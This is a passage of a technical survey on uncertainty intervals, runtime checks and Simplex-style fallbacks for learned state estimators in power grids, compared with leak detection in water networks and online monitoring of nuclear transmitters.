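Suppose 19 cases give errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.5, 2.8, 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.3, 4.9 and 5.9 units. For 90% coverage, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th error is 4.9, so the interval for B is 35.1 to 44.9. For 95% coverage, the rank is 19 and the half-width is 5.9. For 99% coverage, the rank is 19.8, which rounds up to 20. There are only 19 errors, so the interval is infinite until the engineer has at least 99 cases.

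The method assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and the chance that it is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1). Step 3 picks the smallest k for which this chance is at least 1 − α. The argument works for any estimator and any distribution of errors, which is why the method is popular. Pafitis, Panteli and Papadopoulos (2026), for example, apply it to neural networks that predict how much load a cascading failure will disconnect.

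The coverage guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new cases. For one particular calibration set, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of the coverage as Beta(n+1−l, l), where l is (n+1)α rounded down. With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, there is about an 8% chance that the actual coverage is below 80%. With 999 cases and a 95% target, the actual coverage is usually between 93.5% and 96.5%.

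Average coverage does not guarantee coverage for a particular bus or storm, however much data is used. If storms take up 2% of the hours, an interval that contains the truth 97% of the time in ordinary weather and never in a storm still has about 95% coverage overall. An engineer can calibrate storms separately, but a 95% interval then needs at least 19 storm cases, and 19 scans from one storm are closer to one independent case than to 19.

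### Calibration without true values

Calibration needs true values, which are missing where the sensors cannot determine the state. If engineers instead calibrate on WLS estimates computed after the late readings arrive, the interval covers those estimates, including any error from their network model, rather than the true state. They can also hide one meter at a time, as Oberließen did, and calibrate on the hidden readings. This gives a fair measure of the error at metered buses, but utilities do not place meters at random, so the errors at unmetered buses may differ.

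Treating the estimator's own output as the truth would not work, because every calibration error would be zero and so would the width of the interval. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, tested the equivalent for image classifiers, where the method returns a set of possible labels. Their target was 80% coverage on distorted images. On heavily distorted handwritten digits, calibrating with true labels from the original images gave 24% coverage, and calibrating on the distorted images with the classifier's own labels gave 33%. On mildly distorted images from 100 categories, true labels from the original images gave 75% and the classifier's own labels gave 42%. An improved version, which substitutes random labels where the classifier is unsure, reached 93% on the 100-category images, but its sets contained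 15 labels on average, compared with about 6 when true labels for the distorted images were available.

Late true values can still help, because the interval can adapt as they arrive. The common online rule, which Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, build on, adjusts α after each outcome:

α_next = α_now + γ(α_target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the truth fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so 19 hits undo one miss. Six misses in a row take α below zero, and the interval becomes infinite.

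This guarantees the right long-run share of misses under any conditions. But the misses cluster just after a sudden change, and the rule needs the true value before the next step. For line B, that value arrives the next day, so the interval stays at about 40 ± 6 throughout the first evening of charging. Sun and Yu reduce the delay by keeping separate errors for each operating regime and predicting which regime comes next. A control room could do the same for weekends or planned switching, which it knows about in advance.

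### Coverage under changed conditions

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how quickly intervals fail as conditions move away from the training data. It compared 12 methods on seven public engineering datasets, including power plant output, concrete strength and air-quality sensor readings. All the tasks required a model to infer one quantity from others, though none was state estimation.

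They split each dataset in three ways, with increasing separation between training and test conditions. The first was a random split. In the second, the test cases were skewed towards one end of a physical variable, such as temperature, but still overlapped the training cases. The third was a hard shift. In five datasets, the test cases had values beyond the training range, such as the hottest quarter of hours at the power plant. Of the other two, one tested on a new engine fault and the other on a sensor's first winter. The researchers tuned every method on training data only and ran it with five random seeds.

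The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals for six of the methods. Width is a share of the target's full range.

| Method | Random split | Skewed | Skewed, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
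| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Boosted trees with a normal distribution | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88, when it answered | 0.36 |

Under a random split, every conformal method covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under a hard shift, the 11 methods that always return an interval averaged between 40% and 75% coverage. The method that reached 75% used intervals two-thirds as wide as the target's full range. Intervals that wide would rarely help an operator, so developers need to report width alongside coverage, as *Bayesian Bias Learning-Enabled Probabilistic Voltage Estimation with Unknown Uncertainty Modeling of DERs* (2026) does for voltage estimates on a 123-bus grid.

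Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current one. If too few do, it returns an infinite interval, which provides no usable bound. Under a hard shift, this happened 85% of the time on average. That is the right response to conditions absent from the calibration data, but the few finite intervals can still miss the true value. On the concrete data, the method returned finite intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

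The winter sensor data come closest to line B. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range, so no single input looked unusual. But cold weather and ageing had changed what the readings implied about the air, and coverage fell to between 71% and 92%, depending on the method. For the two methods followed most closely, monthly coverage stayed below its earlier level from December to March.

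The benchmark also showed a calibration mistake that grid engineers could easily make. The engine dataset contains many rows from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues assigned rows at random, so that the same engine appeared in both training and calibration data, split conformal coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, and from 90% to 78% in the worst group. The intervals were also about a quarter narrower, so they looked more convincing. Grid engineers would make the same mistake by putting neighbouring minutes of one afternoon in both training and calibration data. Assigning whole days or weeks to one set or the other avoids this.

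### Gaussian-process guarantees

A Gaussian process provides an uncertainty for each prediction without a separate calibration set. It treats the unknown function as a random draw and uses a kernel k(s, s′) to set how closely the values at two inputs s and s′ are related. After training, the variance of the prediction at s is

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − kᵀ(K + σ_ε²I)⁻¹k

where the vector k holds the kernel values between s and the training inputs, K holds those among the training inputs, and σ_ε² is the noise variance. The variance is small near the training inputs and grows away from them. The training outputs do not appear in the formula and affect the variance only through the choice of kernel settings.

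Pareek, Misra and Deka (2023), in *Learning Power Flow with Confidence*, use this to estimate voltage risk, meaning how often and how badly a bus would break its voltage limit over many possible load patterns. A Gaussian process for each bus replaces the slow power-flow solver. Suppose its prediction is off by more than ε with probability at most δ. Then, with probability 1 − β, the error in the estimated average violation is at most

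Lε + 2Mδ + ε_h

L limits how fast the violation score changes with voltage, M limits the size of the score, and ε_h is the sampling error, which shrinks as the number of sampled load patterns grows. Other machine-learning models need a large test set to establish δ, but Pareek and colleagues take it from the Gaussian distribution, only 0.006% of which lies more than four standard deviations from the mean.

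The guarantee therefore rests on several assumptions:

- The voltages at different load patterns are jointly Gaussian under the chosen kernel.
- The loads follow a known distribution. In the tests on 118 and 500 buses, each active load varied by at most 10% from its base value.
- The network layout is fixed, and the power-flow equations describe the real grid.
- Every load is an input, so the method does not have to infer a state from a few meters.

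Within these limits, 67 to 109 power-flow solutions were enough to train each model on a 500-bus system. The estimated probability of a violation was 1 to 16 percentage points too high at all five buses tested. This error is on the safe side and is consistent with a theorem in the paper.

The claimed speed-up is less convincing. Pareek and colleagues report that their method takes under 90 seconds for one bus, compared with 4,205 seconds for the 20,500 ordinary power-flow solutions they say are needed for an error of 0.06. But the formula they cite gives about 512 solutions, which would take about 105 seconds, and each solution covers every bus at once.

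The first assumption is the hardest to justify, because the training data cannot show how the function behaves elsewhere. In the benchmark, using the kernel that did best on training data raised the conformal Gaussian process's coverage under a hard shift from 25% to 72% on one dataset, but lowered it from 100% to 54% on another. A different kind of bound avoids the Gaussian assumption but requires a limit on the function's norm, which approximately measures how rough the function is. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that this limit is rarely known and that the usual ways of guessing it invalidate the guarantee.

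Caetano and colleagues relax the fixed-layout assumption. They give each bus its own Gaussian process, with inputs that include how sensitive the local voltage is to changes in the network. With up to three components out of service on a 1,354-bus system, the typical voltage error was 0.0023 per unit.

For line B, a Gaussian process would do no better than split conformal prediction. A reading of 50 on A is in the middle of the training data, so the process would return about 40 ± 6.

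### Checks on each scan

The interval and the estimate come from the same history, so the safety layer also needs checks that draw on other information.

| Check | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and condition number of H | Too few working meters to determine the state | Wrong readings or a wrong network map |
| Measurement residuals | A faulty meter with enough others around it, and some wrong switch positions | Errors that agree with one another, or lie where no meter responds |
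| Distance from the training data | Readings unlike any seen before | Familiar readings with a new meaning |
| Disagreement with an independent estimator | A fault in one of the two | A fault they share |

The rank test is the only one of the four that flags line B. But it flags B on every scan, with or without the chargers, and operators learn nothing new from an alarm that never clears. Engineers should mark permanently undetermined lines on the display and keep the alarm for changes, such as a line losing its meter.

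A condition-number threshold can also be too lenient. Suppose the substation has the weak voltmeter from the earlier example and A's meter has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The condition number of HᵀWH is then only about 10⁴, far below the 10¹³ that separated observable from unobservable cases in Jolotia and Pareek's tests. A more useful figure is the standard deviation that the live meters alone give each line flow,

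√(cᵀ(HᵀWH)⁻¹c)

where c lists the coefficients of that flow. For B it is 100 units on a line rated at 80, so the alarm can compare it directly with the rating.

The residual at A is zero, so the residual check passes. Residual checks can also miss errors on well-metered lines. Jolotia and Pareek point out that a large error at a leverage point, a reading with unusually strong influence on the estimate, pulls the estimate towards itself and goes undetected.

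A distance check asks whether the current inputs resemble the training inputs. The weights in weighted conformal prediction provide one through the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective size is 100 when 100 cases have equal weights, but close to 1 when one case has nearly all the weight. Under the skewed test conditions, Lawal and colleagues' method abstained in at most 1% of cases on datasets with an effective size above 120, and in 76% of cases on the dataset with an effective size of 7. A reading of 50 is ordinary on line B, so it passes the check. In the winter sensor data, most of the readings would have passed a check that compared each input with its earlier range, but the weighted method, which uses all the inputs together, abstained on 68% of them.

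A second estimator helps only if it can fail differently from the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which concerns autonomous vehicles, warns that redundant learned components tend to share design faults and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. Another neural network trained on the same history would also return 40 for B, and so would WLS with a pseudo-measurement from that history. The call that resolved MISO's problem in 2003 worked because the neighbouring coordinator had its own information about the line.

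The only live check that the chargers fail is therefore one that was already failing. Smart-meter data show the chargers a day later, so the safety layer should compare each day's estimates with those readings when they arrive. In the benchmark, the increase in a method's prediction error was a good indicator of how much coverage it had lost.

### The Simplex design

When a check fails, a fallback has to take over. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article on using simplicity to control complexity. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on critical systems without putting those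 systems at risk.

The safe controller can do much less than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental, because a vehicle's safe controller may only need to stop the vehicle. Similarly, a control room's fallback could forbid any action that adds load to lines whose flow is uncertain, without having to estimate every voltage.

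A safe controller works only from certain states, known as its region of attraction. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the system is still inside that region, so a small region forces it to intervene early and often. To address this in mobile robots, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a system that chooses among several safe controllers, prepared in advance, according to conditions. The system stayed safe when they injected faults. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, operators could have cut load around Cleveland and Akron as a fallback, but its region had nearly disappeared by the time they understood that they needed it.

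An ordinary Simplex monitor checks the system's state, but here the state itself is uncertain. If the monitor takes line B's loading from the learned estimator, it gets a value of 40 and never switches to the fallback. It has to use raw readings, switch positions and the checks above.

The monitor also has to decide when to switch back from the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this only when the system is safe and stable. For an estimator, a requirement such as 15 consecutive clean scans would prevent rapid switching back and forth. If the learned estimate of a flow is 40 and the fallback's is 46, each switch gives an automatic controller the same input as a sudden 6-unit change in load.

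### A fallback at work in grid security

Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, applies a similar division of labour to contingency analysis. A full power-flow calculation for every possible line outage is slow, so operators use a fast linear approximation to decide which outages they can skip. The approximation is the part that nobody fully trusts, and the full calculation is the fallback. For each operating point, the method works as follows:

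1. Score every outage with the approximation, with higher scores for more dangerous ones.
2. Pick a random sample of outages and run the full calculation on them.
3. Starting from the strictest score threshold, relax it for as long as the sample shows, with 90% confidence, that at most 15% of the outages below it would overload a line.
4. Run the full calculation on every outage above the threshold and skip the remaining ones.

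If the sample contains no overloads, it must include at least 15 outages below the threshold for a 15% limit (ln(0.1)/ln(0.85), rounded up) and at least 45 for a 5% limit.

The table compares this with simpler rules on a 1,354-bus system whose operating conditions had moved away from the historical ones.

| Rule for skipping outages | Skipped outages that would cause an overload | Share of full calculations run |
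|---|---|---|
| Approximation predicts no overload | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same, with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold calibrated on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Threshold from a fresh random sample | 1.1% | 47% |

The third rule, a form of split conformal prediction, failed because the past cases were no longer exchangeable with the present ones. The fresh sample comes from the present operating point, so the guarantee it provides does not depend on the past cases or on the quality of the approximation. A poor approximation slows the method but does not make it unsafe. When Manoharan switched a 300-bus system to a controller that minimised cost and ignored possible outages, the method had to run 84% of the full calculations.

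A 15% limit is loose for operators whose systems must survive any single outage, and Manoharan does not offer the method as a replacement for complete checks where rules require them. With a 1% limit, the method ran every calculation on the two smaller systems and 76% of them on the largest.

It also takes the operating point as given. If that point comes from an estimator that puts B at 40 when it carries 95, the full calculations are exact but start from the wrong grid state. An estimator needs its own random audit, based on meter readings because computation alone cannot show what B carries. Where smart meters can respond on request, the control room could poll a random few each hour and compare their readings with the estimates. Fifteen random checks without a serious error would show, with 90% confidence, that fewer than about 15% of the estimates for that group of meters are seriously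 wrong.

### Counting the alarms

An estimator that produces one estimate a minute runs 1,440 times a day. If a check wrongly fails on 1% of healthy scans, it raises about 14 false alarms a day. With four independent checks at 1% each, at least one wrongly fails on 3.9% of scans, or about 57 a day. If the software instead tests 100 buses separately, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, at least one test wrongly fails on 9.5% of scans, or about 137 a day.

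Even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose serious estimator failures happen once a month, the safety layer catches 90% of them, and its overall false-alarm rate is 0.1%. In 30 days, it raises on average 43 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 49 is real. An operator who has investigated 48 false alarms has good reason to expect the next to be false too, and may clear it without looking. Someone may also switch a check off and forget to switch it back on, as a MISO analyst did with the estimator's trigger in 2003. The display should therefore show whether each check is running.

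Requiring three failed scans in a row before sounding the alarm would cut false alarms from 14 a day to about one every two years if the failures were independent. But failures are rarely independent, because a drifting meter or an unusual afternoon can make a check fail for hours. The rule also delays a real alarm by two minutes, which is tolerable when operators have 30 minutes to restore security, but probably not when the estimate feeds an automatic controller.

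It is better to handle most alarms automatically. The software can switch to the fallback and log the event, alerting the operator only if the fallback stays in use or an important line is affected. This makes false alarms less disruptive, although every needless switch still limits what the operator can do. Engineers can measure the disruption by running the safety layer on a few months of live data before connecting it to anything, and counting how long the fallback would have been in use.

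### Whether the fallback works when it is needed

WLS, the obvious fallback for a learned estimator, can fail on the same scans as the estimator. Suppose WLS fails to converge on 50 of 10,000 scans, so it is available 99.5% of the time. The safety layer rejects the learned estimate on 100 scans, and WLS also fails on 45 of these because missing meters cause both problems. WLS is therefore available for only 55% of the scans on which the control room needs it.

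The right fallback therefore depends on which check failed.

| What triggered the switch | Is WLS likely to work? | A fallback that could |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions, all meters working | Yes | WLS |
| One faulty meter | Yes, if enough others remain | WLS without that meter |
| Lost meters, state undetermined | No, or it may return a poor estimate | Recent estimate with a widening margin, then worst-case limits |
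| Wrong switch position | No, it uses the same network map | Confirm the position by telephone, and hold new switching until then |
| Two estimators disagree | Unclear, it may be the one at fault | Use the higher loading for each line |

Engineers can calibrate the widening margin from the archive by comparing estimates with the flows 5, 10 and 20 minutes later and taking the conformal half-width for each delay. These margins assume that the grid keeps behaving as it did in the archive, so they should expire after a set time. The control room can then fall back on worst-case voltage limits like Chen and Roald's.

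A test of the fallback should start from the conditions that trigger it. Engineers can collect every archived scan that fails a check and add simulated scans with disconnected meters, misreported switches and loads beyond the training range. They then run the whole sequence on each scan, from the check to switching to the fallback to the operating decision, and count how often the grid ends up within its limits. An average over ordinary scans is a poor measure of this, since the fallback is idle on nearly all of them.

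For line B, WLS has no unique answer, and any recent estimate is wrong for the same reason as the current one, so the remaining fallback is a worst-case limit. If a fuse disconnects B at 100 units, the control room knows only that the load is between 0 and 100, a range that includes overloads. It can refuse to transfer more customers to B, and it can request readings from the smart meters or send a crew. Because B never has a meter, these restrictions would be permanent, and a meter on the incoming supply may well cost less.

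## Water networks and nuclear instruments: the same problem under other physics

Most junctions in a water network are in the same position as line B, because no live meter records how much water leaves the pipes there. Nuclear plants, at the other extreme, have several sensors on each important quantity, and their engineers use past data to work out which sensors have drifted.

### Heads and flows

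The state of a water network is the head at each junction and the flow in each pipe. A junction's head is its pressure, expressed as the height of a column of water, plus its elevation.

Two laws connect heads and flows. Mass balance requires the flow into a junction to equal the flow out plus whatever leaves the network there. A head-loss law describes how friction uses up head along a pipe. In the common Hazen–Williams form it is

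Δh = 10.67 L Q^1.852 / (C^1.852 D^4.87)

where Δh is the head lost in metres, L the length, D the diameter, Q the flow in cubic metres per second and C a coefficient that is higher for smoother pipes. The heads at the two ends of a pipe therefore fix its flow, just as the voltages at the two ends of a line do on a grid.

The exponent on D makes the physical model very sensitive to errors in pipe diameter. If deposits have narrowed a pipe by 10% since someone entered its diameter in the database, the pipe loses 67% more head than the model predicts for the same flow.

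### Leaks that look like demand

Suppose a single main runs from a reservoir to junction J, which has a pressure sensor, and on to junction K, which has none. At the usual flow of 20 litres per second, the head falls by 4 metres between the reservoir and J. If the flow rises to 22 litres per second, this loss grows by a factor of 1.1^1.852 to 4.77 metres, so the reading at J drops by 0.77 metres.

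A leak of 2 litres per second at J would explain this, and so would a leak at K or extra customer use at either place. Mass balance includes only the total withdrawal at each junction, so reassigning 2 litres per second from demand to leakage leaves every head and flow unchanged. This is an exact null direction. A pressure sensor at K would show where the water leaves, but even a sensor at every junction could not distinguish a leak from customer use.

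Consumption meters can distinguish a leak from high demand, and so, to some extent, can changes over time. Customers use little water at night, but a leak keeps running. Its flow is roughly proportional to the square root of the pressure, so it rises by about 10% if the pressure recovers from 25 to 30 metres overnight. Leaks that grow over several weeks are harder to recognise because demand also rises gradually towards summer. An estimator trained only on leak-free records would attribute the low pressure to high demand.

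*Battle of the Leakage Detection and Isolation Methods* (Vrachimis, Eliades and colleagues, 2022) describes a benchmark for measuring the problem. Its simulated network, L-Town, is based on a coastal city in Cyprus and has 782 junctions, 905 pipes and about 10,000 consumers. It has 33 pressure sensors, three flow meters and 82 consumption meters. That is about 0.15 readings per unknown head, compared with about two per unknown in a well-metered transmission grid.

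The sensors are also unevenly spread. *Dual Unscented Kalman Filter Architecture for Sensor Fusion in Water Networks* (2024) lists 29 pressure sensors for 655 junctions in residential Area A, one for 31 junctions in commercial Area B, and three for 92 in industrial Area C. All the consumption meters are in Area C. Even so, *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) describes leaks there as difficult to detect, because demand is by far the most volatile.

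### Learned estimators for water

Graph neural networks suit water systems because they can follow the layout of the pipes. Researchers use "state estimation" for two tasks. *Scalable and Robust Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Water Distribution Systems* (2025) addresses one of them with a network that takes the demand at every consumer node and the head at every reservoir, and returns all the other heads and flows. This is the water equivalent of the power-flow problem. A fast answer is useful for simulating thousands of possible leaks, but a control room does not know every demand, and the inputs omit any undiscovered leak.

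The other task starts from a few pressure readings. *Multiple Leak Localization in Water Distribution Networks through Graph Neural Networks* (2026) first fills in the missing heads by interpolating over the pipe network, then passes the complete pressure map to a graph network that locates several leaks at once. In its standard form, this kind of interpolation makes each unmetered head h_i a weighted average of its neighbours' heads h_j, so that

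Σ w_ij (h_j − h_i) = 0

If flow were proportional to the difference in head, with w_ij as the constant, this would be the mass balance at a junction where no water leaves the network. The interpolated map is therefore smooth where an unmetered leak would cause a dip in head. The graph network can still learn which sensor patterns go with which leaks, but the interpolated values add no measurements to those from the sensors.

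Sensor placement therefore matters a great deal, as *The impact of sensor placement on graph-neural-network-based leakage detection* (2026) stresses. *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (2026) tests this for a system that can decline to name a leak zone. It compares two layouts on a network called City D, with 23 sensors and noise of 0.15 metres. One layout places the sensors to detect as many simulated leaks as possible, and the other places them to tell zones apart.

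| | Placed to detect leaks | Placed to tell zones apart |
|---|---|---|
| Zone classification score on simulated leaks | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Precision of the system's decisions | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Simulated leaks covered, at a 0.45-metre threshold | 34.7% | 30.0% |

The second layout had a much better classification score, but its decisions were no more precise and it covered fewer leaks. The developers kept the first layout. In both layouts, about two-thirds of the simulated leaks fell outside the sensors' coverage at a threshold of three times the noise. The estimator is right to abstain on those leaks. A utility that wants to find them needs more sensors or another kind of search.

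### The L-Town competition

In 2020, 18 teams competed to find leaks in a simulated year of L-Town data. They received a second year of data for training, along with a hydraulic model that contained realistic errors. Its pipe lengths, diameters and roughness coefficients were each off by up to 10%. Under the head-loss formula, errors of that size could make the model's loss for a single pipe anywhere from about half to more than twice the real one. The model also showed two closed pipes as open, the same kind of error that made MISO's estimator fail in 2003.

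The test year contained 23 leaks. A team's score rose by €0.80 for each cubic metre of water saved by locating a leak to within 300 metres, and fell by up to €500 for each visit by a repair crew. The table lists the six winners and the stages at which they used a hydraulic model.

| Team | Leaks found | False alarms | Score | Hydraulic model used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongji | 13 | 3 | €264,873 | Detecting and locating |
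| Under Pressure | 15 | 4 | €260,562 | Detecting and locating |
| IRI | 10 | 1 | €210,772 | Locating, in Areas B and C |
| Leakbusters | 11 | 7 | €195,490 | Locating |
| Tsinghua | 11 | 5 | €167,981 | Detecting and locating |
| UNIFE | 10 | 4 | €127,626 | Detecting and locating |

A perfect score was €523,154, and the best teams scored about half of that. Vrachimis and colleagues leave open how high even an ideal method could score with the available sensors.

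All six winners used a hydraulic model somewhere. IRI used one everywhere except Area A, which has most of the pressure sensors, and there it interpolated between the sensors instead. Leakbusters detected leaks with linear regressions between pairs of sensors, but needed simulations to locate them. Vrachimis and colleagues list machine learning or similar techniques in four of the 18 entries, and of those four only Tsinghua's was among the winners. One of the other three trained a neural network with five hidden layers on 400 simulations to identify the leaking pipe from the 33 pressure readings. Another relied on decision trees and used no hydraulic model.

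This is good evidence that even an inaccurate physical model helps to locate leaks when sensors are sparse. It is much weaker evidence against today's graph networks, because nobody entered one. The benchmark was also easier than locating leaks in a real city, since its sensor data had no errors beyond rounding, no delays and no gaps.

Under this scoring, a false alarm costs little compared with the average leak. A wasted visit costs as much as 625 cubic metres of water, which the smallest leaks in the benchmark would lose in about six days. The average leak lost 28,432 cubic metres, worth as much as 45 wasted visits. False alarms can still add up, however. One team found ten leaks, as many as IRI, but raised 210 false alarms and scored only €39,381.

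### Predicting each sensor from past records

Nuclear plants rely on transmitters that report pressure, level and flow. Their calibration can drift, so technicians check them by hand when the reactor shuts down for refuelling. About 90% need no adjustment. Online monitoring uses data from the running plant to identify the transmitters that need adjusting.

One method is auto-associative kernel regression (AAKR), which predicts every sensor from similar past records of all the sensors. "Auto-associative" means that the same sensors are both the inputs and the outputs. NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, which university researchers wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2008, sets out the steps:

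1. Calculate the distance from the current readings x to each stored record X_i, d_i = √Σ_j (X_ij − x_j)².
2. Give each record a weight that falls with distance, such as w_i = exp(−d_i²/h²).
3. Predict the readings with the weighted average x̂ = Σ w_i X_i / Σ w_i.
4. Investigate any sensor whose residual, x_j − x̂_j, exceeds a limit.

The bandwidth h sets how similar a record must be to affect the prediction. If h is very small, the prediction jumps from one stored record to the next, and if it is very large, the prediction stays close to the average of all the records, whatever the plant is doing.

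AAKR's estimates are weighted averages of stored records, so they cannot fall outside the range of those records. If a healthy plant moves into a new operating range, AAKR reports healthy sensors as faulty. *On-Line Monitoring to Detect Sensor and Process Degradation under Normal Operational Transients* notes that researchers have validated online monitoring for plants running at steady power, but have documented little about plants that follow changes in demand.

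### Spillover

The drifting sensor is also one of the inputs, so it affects the predictions used to check it. Suppose three related sensors have always read the same value, and the stored records are (50, 50, 50), (60, 60, 60) and (70, 70, 70). The true value is now 60, but sensor 1 has drifted up to 66. With h = 10, the three records get weights of 0.010, 0.698 and 0.115, and the method gives the following results.

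| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Reading | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| Prediction | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Residual | 4.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

The drift has moved all three predictions. The residual for sensor 1 is about a fifth smaller than its actual drift, and the two healthy sensors appear to read low, which engineers call spillover. With an alarm limit of 1 unit, the software would flag all three sensors.

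The share of a drift that passes into the sensor's own prediction is the auto-sensitivity, S, and the share that passes into another sensor's prediction is the cross-sensitivity. Both are 0.21 here. The residual is

residual = drift × (1 − S)

so if a prediction is uncertain by U, the smallest drift that the method can reliably detect is U/(1 − S). With an uncertainty of 1% and S = 0.2, that is 1.25%.

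The NRC review used four simulated signals to compare AAKR with a neural network and with the multivariate state estimation technique (MSET), which is closely related to kernel regression. The ranges cover all four signals.

| Method | Mean squared error, healthy sensors | Auto-sensitivity | Cross-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAKR | 0.003–0.015 | 0.62–0.84 | 0.07–0.22 |
| MSET | 0.022–0.195 | 0.39–0.54 | 0.09–0.29 |
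| Neural network | 0.020–0.131 | 0.47–0.61 | 0.13–0.41 |

AAKR was the most accurate method on healthy sensors and the worst at exposing sensor drift. At an auto-sensitivity of 0.84, only 16% of the drift appears in the residual. An engineer who chose by test accuracy would therefore pick the method that shows the least drift in its residuals. The signals in the dataset were only weakly related, so all three methods should do better on a plant's closely related sensors, and the review warns against ranking them on one dataset. But it is easy to see why accuracy and drift detection conflict, since a model can predict healthy readings very well by nearly copying its inputs, and such a model also copies most of any drift.

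Sensors that drift together are even harder to detect. If all three sensors in the example read 70 when the true value is 60, AAKR predicts 69.5 and the residuals almost vanish. The same problem arises when two meters share a badly configured transformer. Including other quantities in the model, such as temperatures, helps because they no longer fit the false pressure.

### What the US regulator has accepted

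In 2000 the NRC accepted the general idea of using online monitoring to extend calibration intervals, but it did not endorse an algorithm. It also set 14 requirements, including that a plant put a numerical bound on every uncertainty in the predicted values. According to Shumaker's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, the industry found a few of these requirements too restrictive and expensive, and did not use the approval.

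Learned models did serve as diagnostic tools. The industry's research institute tested kernel-based software on six US plants, and MSET software at the Palo Verde plant detected a failed temperature sensor and a failed pump seal. For calibration monitoring, however, the NRC in 2007 considered neural networks inherently nondeterministic and too unpredictable. A trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. The concern applies more strongly to training, given how differently Oberließen's 20 networks behaved in the field.

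The method that the NRC eventually approved, from Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), compares each transmitter with the average of the redundant transmitters that measure the same quantity. It does not learn from past records. *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* explains the reasoning, and the NRC issued the final evaluation on August 11, 2021.

The most direct evidence came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant that ran online monitoring and manual calibration side by side. The two methods gave the same result in 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, monitoring flagged a transmitter that technicians found to be sound, which wastes labour but does no harm. In about 0.5%, technicians found a fault that monitoring had missed.

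That last figure should be calculated as a share of the transmitters that had drifted. If about 10% had drifted, as in the US calibration data, then monitoring missed about one in 20 of them. AMS argued that this was still better than manual practice, in which technicians also make mistakes. The NRC staff also had drift studies covering dozens of reactors, and a failure analysis in which drift monitoring could identify 31 of the 35 ways a transmitter could fail.

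The approval has several limits:

- It covers only transmitters that work by sensing pressure or differential pressure.
- Technicians must still calibrate at least one transmitter in each group by a set deadline, called the backstop, in case the whole group drifts together. The Sizewell B data showed no such drift, but averaging could not detect it.
- A transmitter may spend its life far below the reading at which it should trigger a shutdown. If the plant cannot justify confidence in that unused part of the range, the transmitter stays on the old schedule.
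- Each plant must apply for its own licence amendment and address five further items, including how it sets the alarm limit and whether errors come from the transmitter or from the equipment that carries its signal.

Units 1 and 2 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first US reactors to adopt the method, according to AMS. The NRC has since approved it for the Brunswick, Catawba, McGuire and Robinson plants, in response to an application dated October 9, 2025. The NRC's contractors had studied calibration data from McGuire in the early 1990s, so the method took about three decades to go from research to routine use there. Later in October 2025, Florida Power & Light requested the same change for St. Lucie, Point Beach and Seabrook in *Fleet License Amendment Request 25-01* (2025).

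### How the three systems compare

| | Transmission grid | Water network | Nuclear transmitters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | About two readings per unknown | About 0.15 in L-Town | Several sensors on one quantity |
| Speed of harm | Minutes | Days to months for most leaks | None until the plant needs a shutdown, then seconds |
| Physical model | Good line constants, but switch positions change | Uncertain pipes, valves and demands | Not needed to compare redundant sensors |
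| Fallback | WLS, then load cuts | A crew with listening equipment | Manual calibration |

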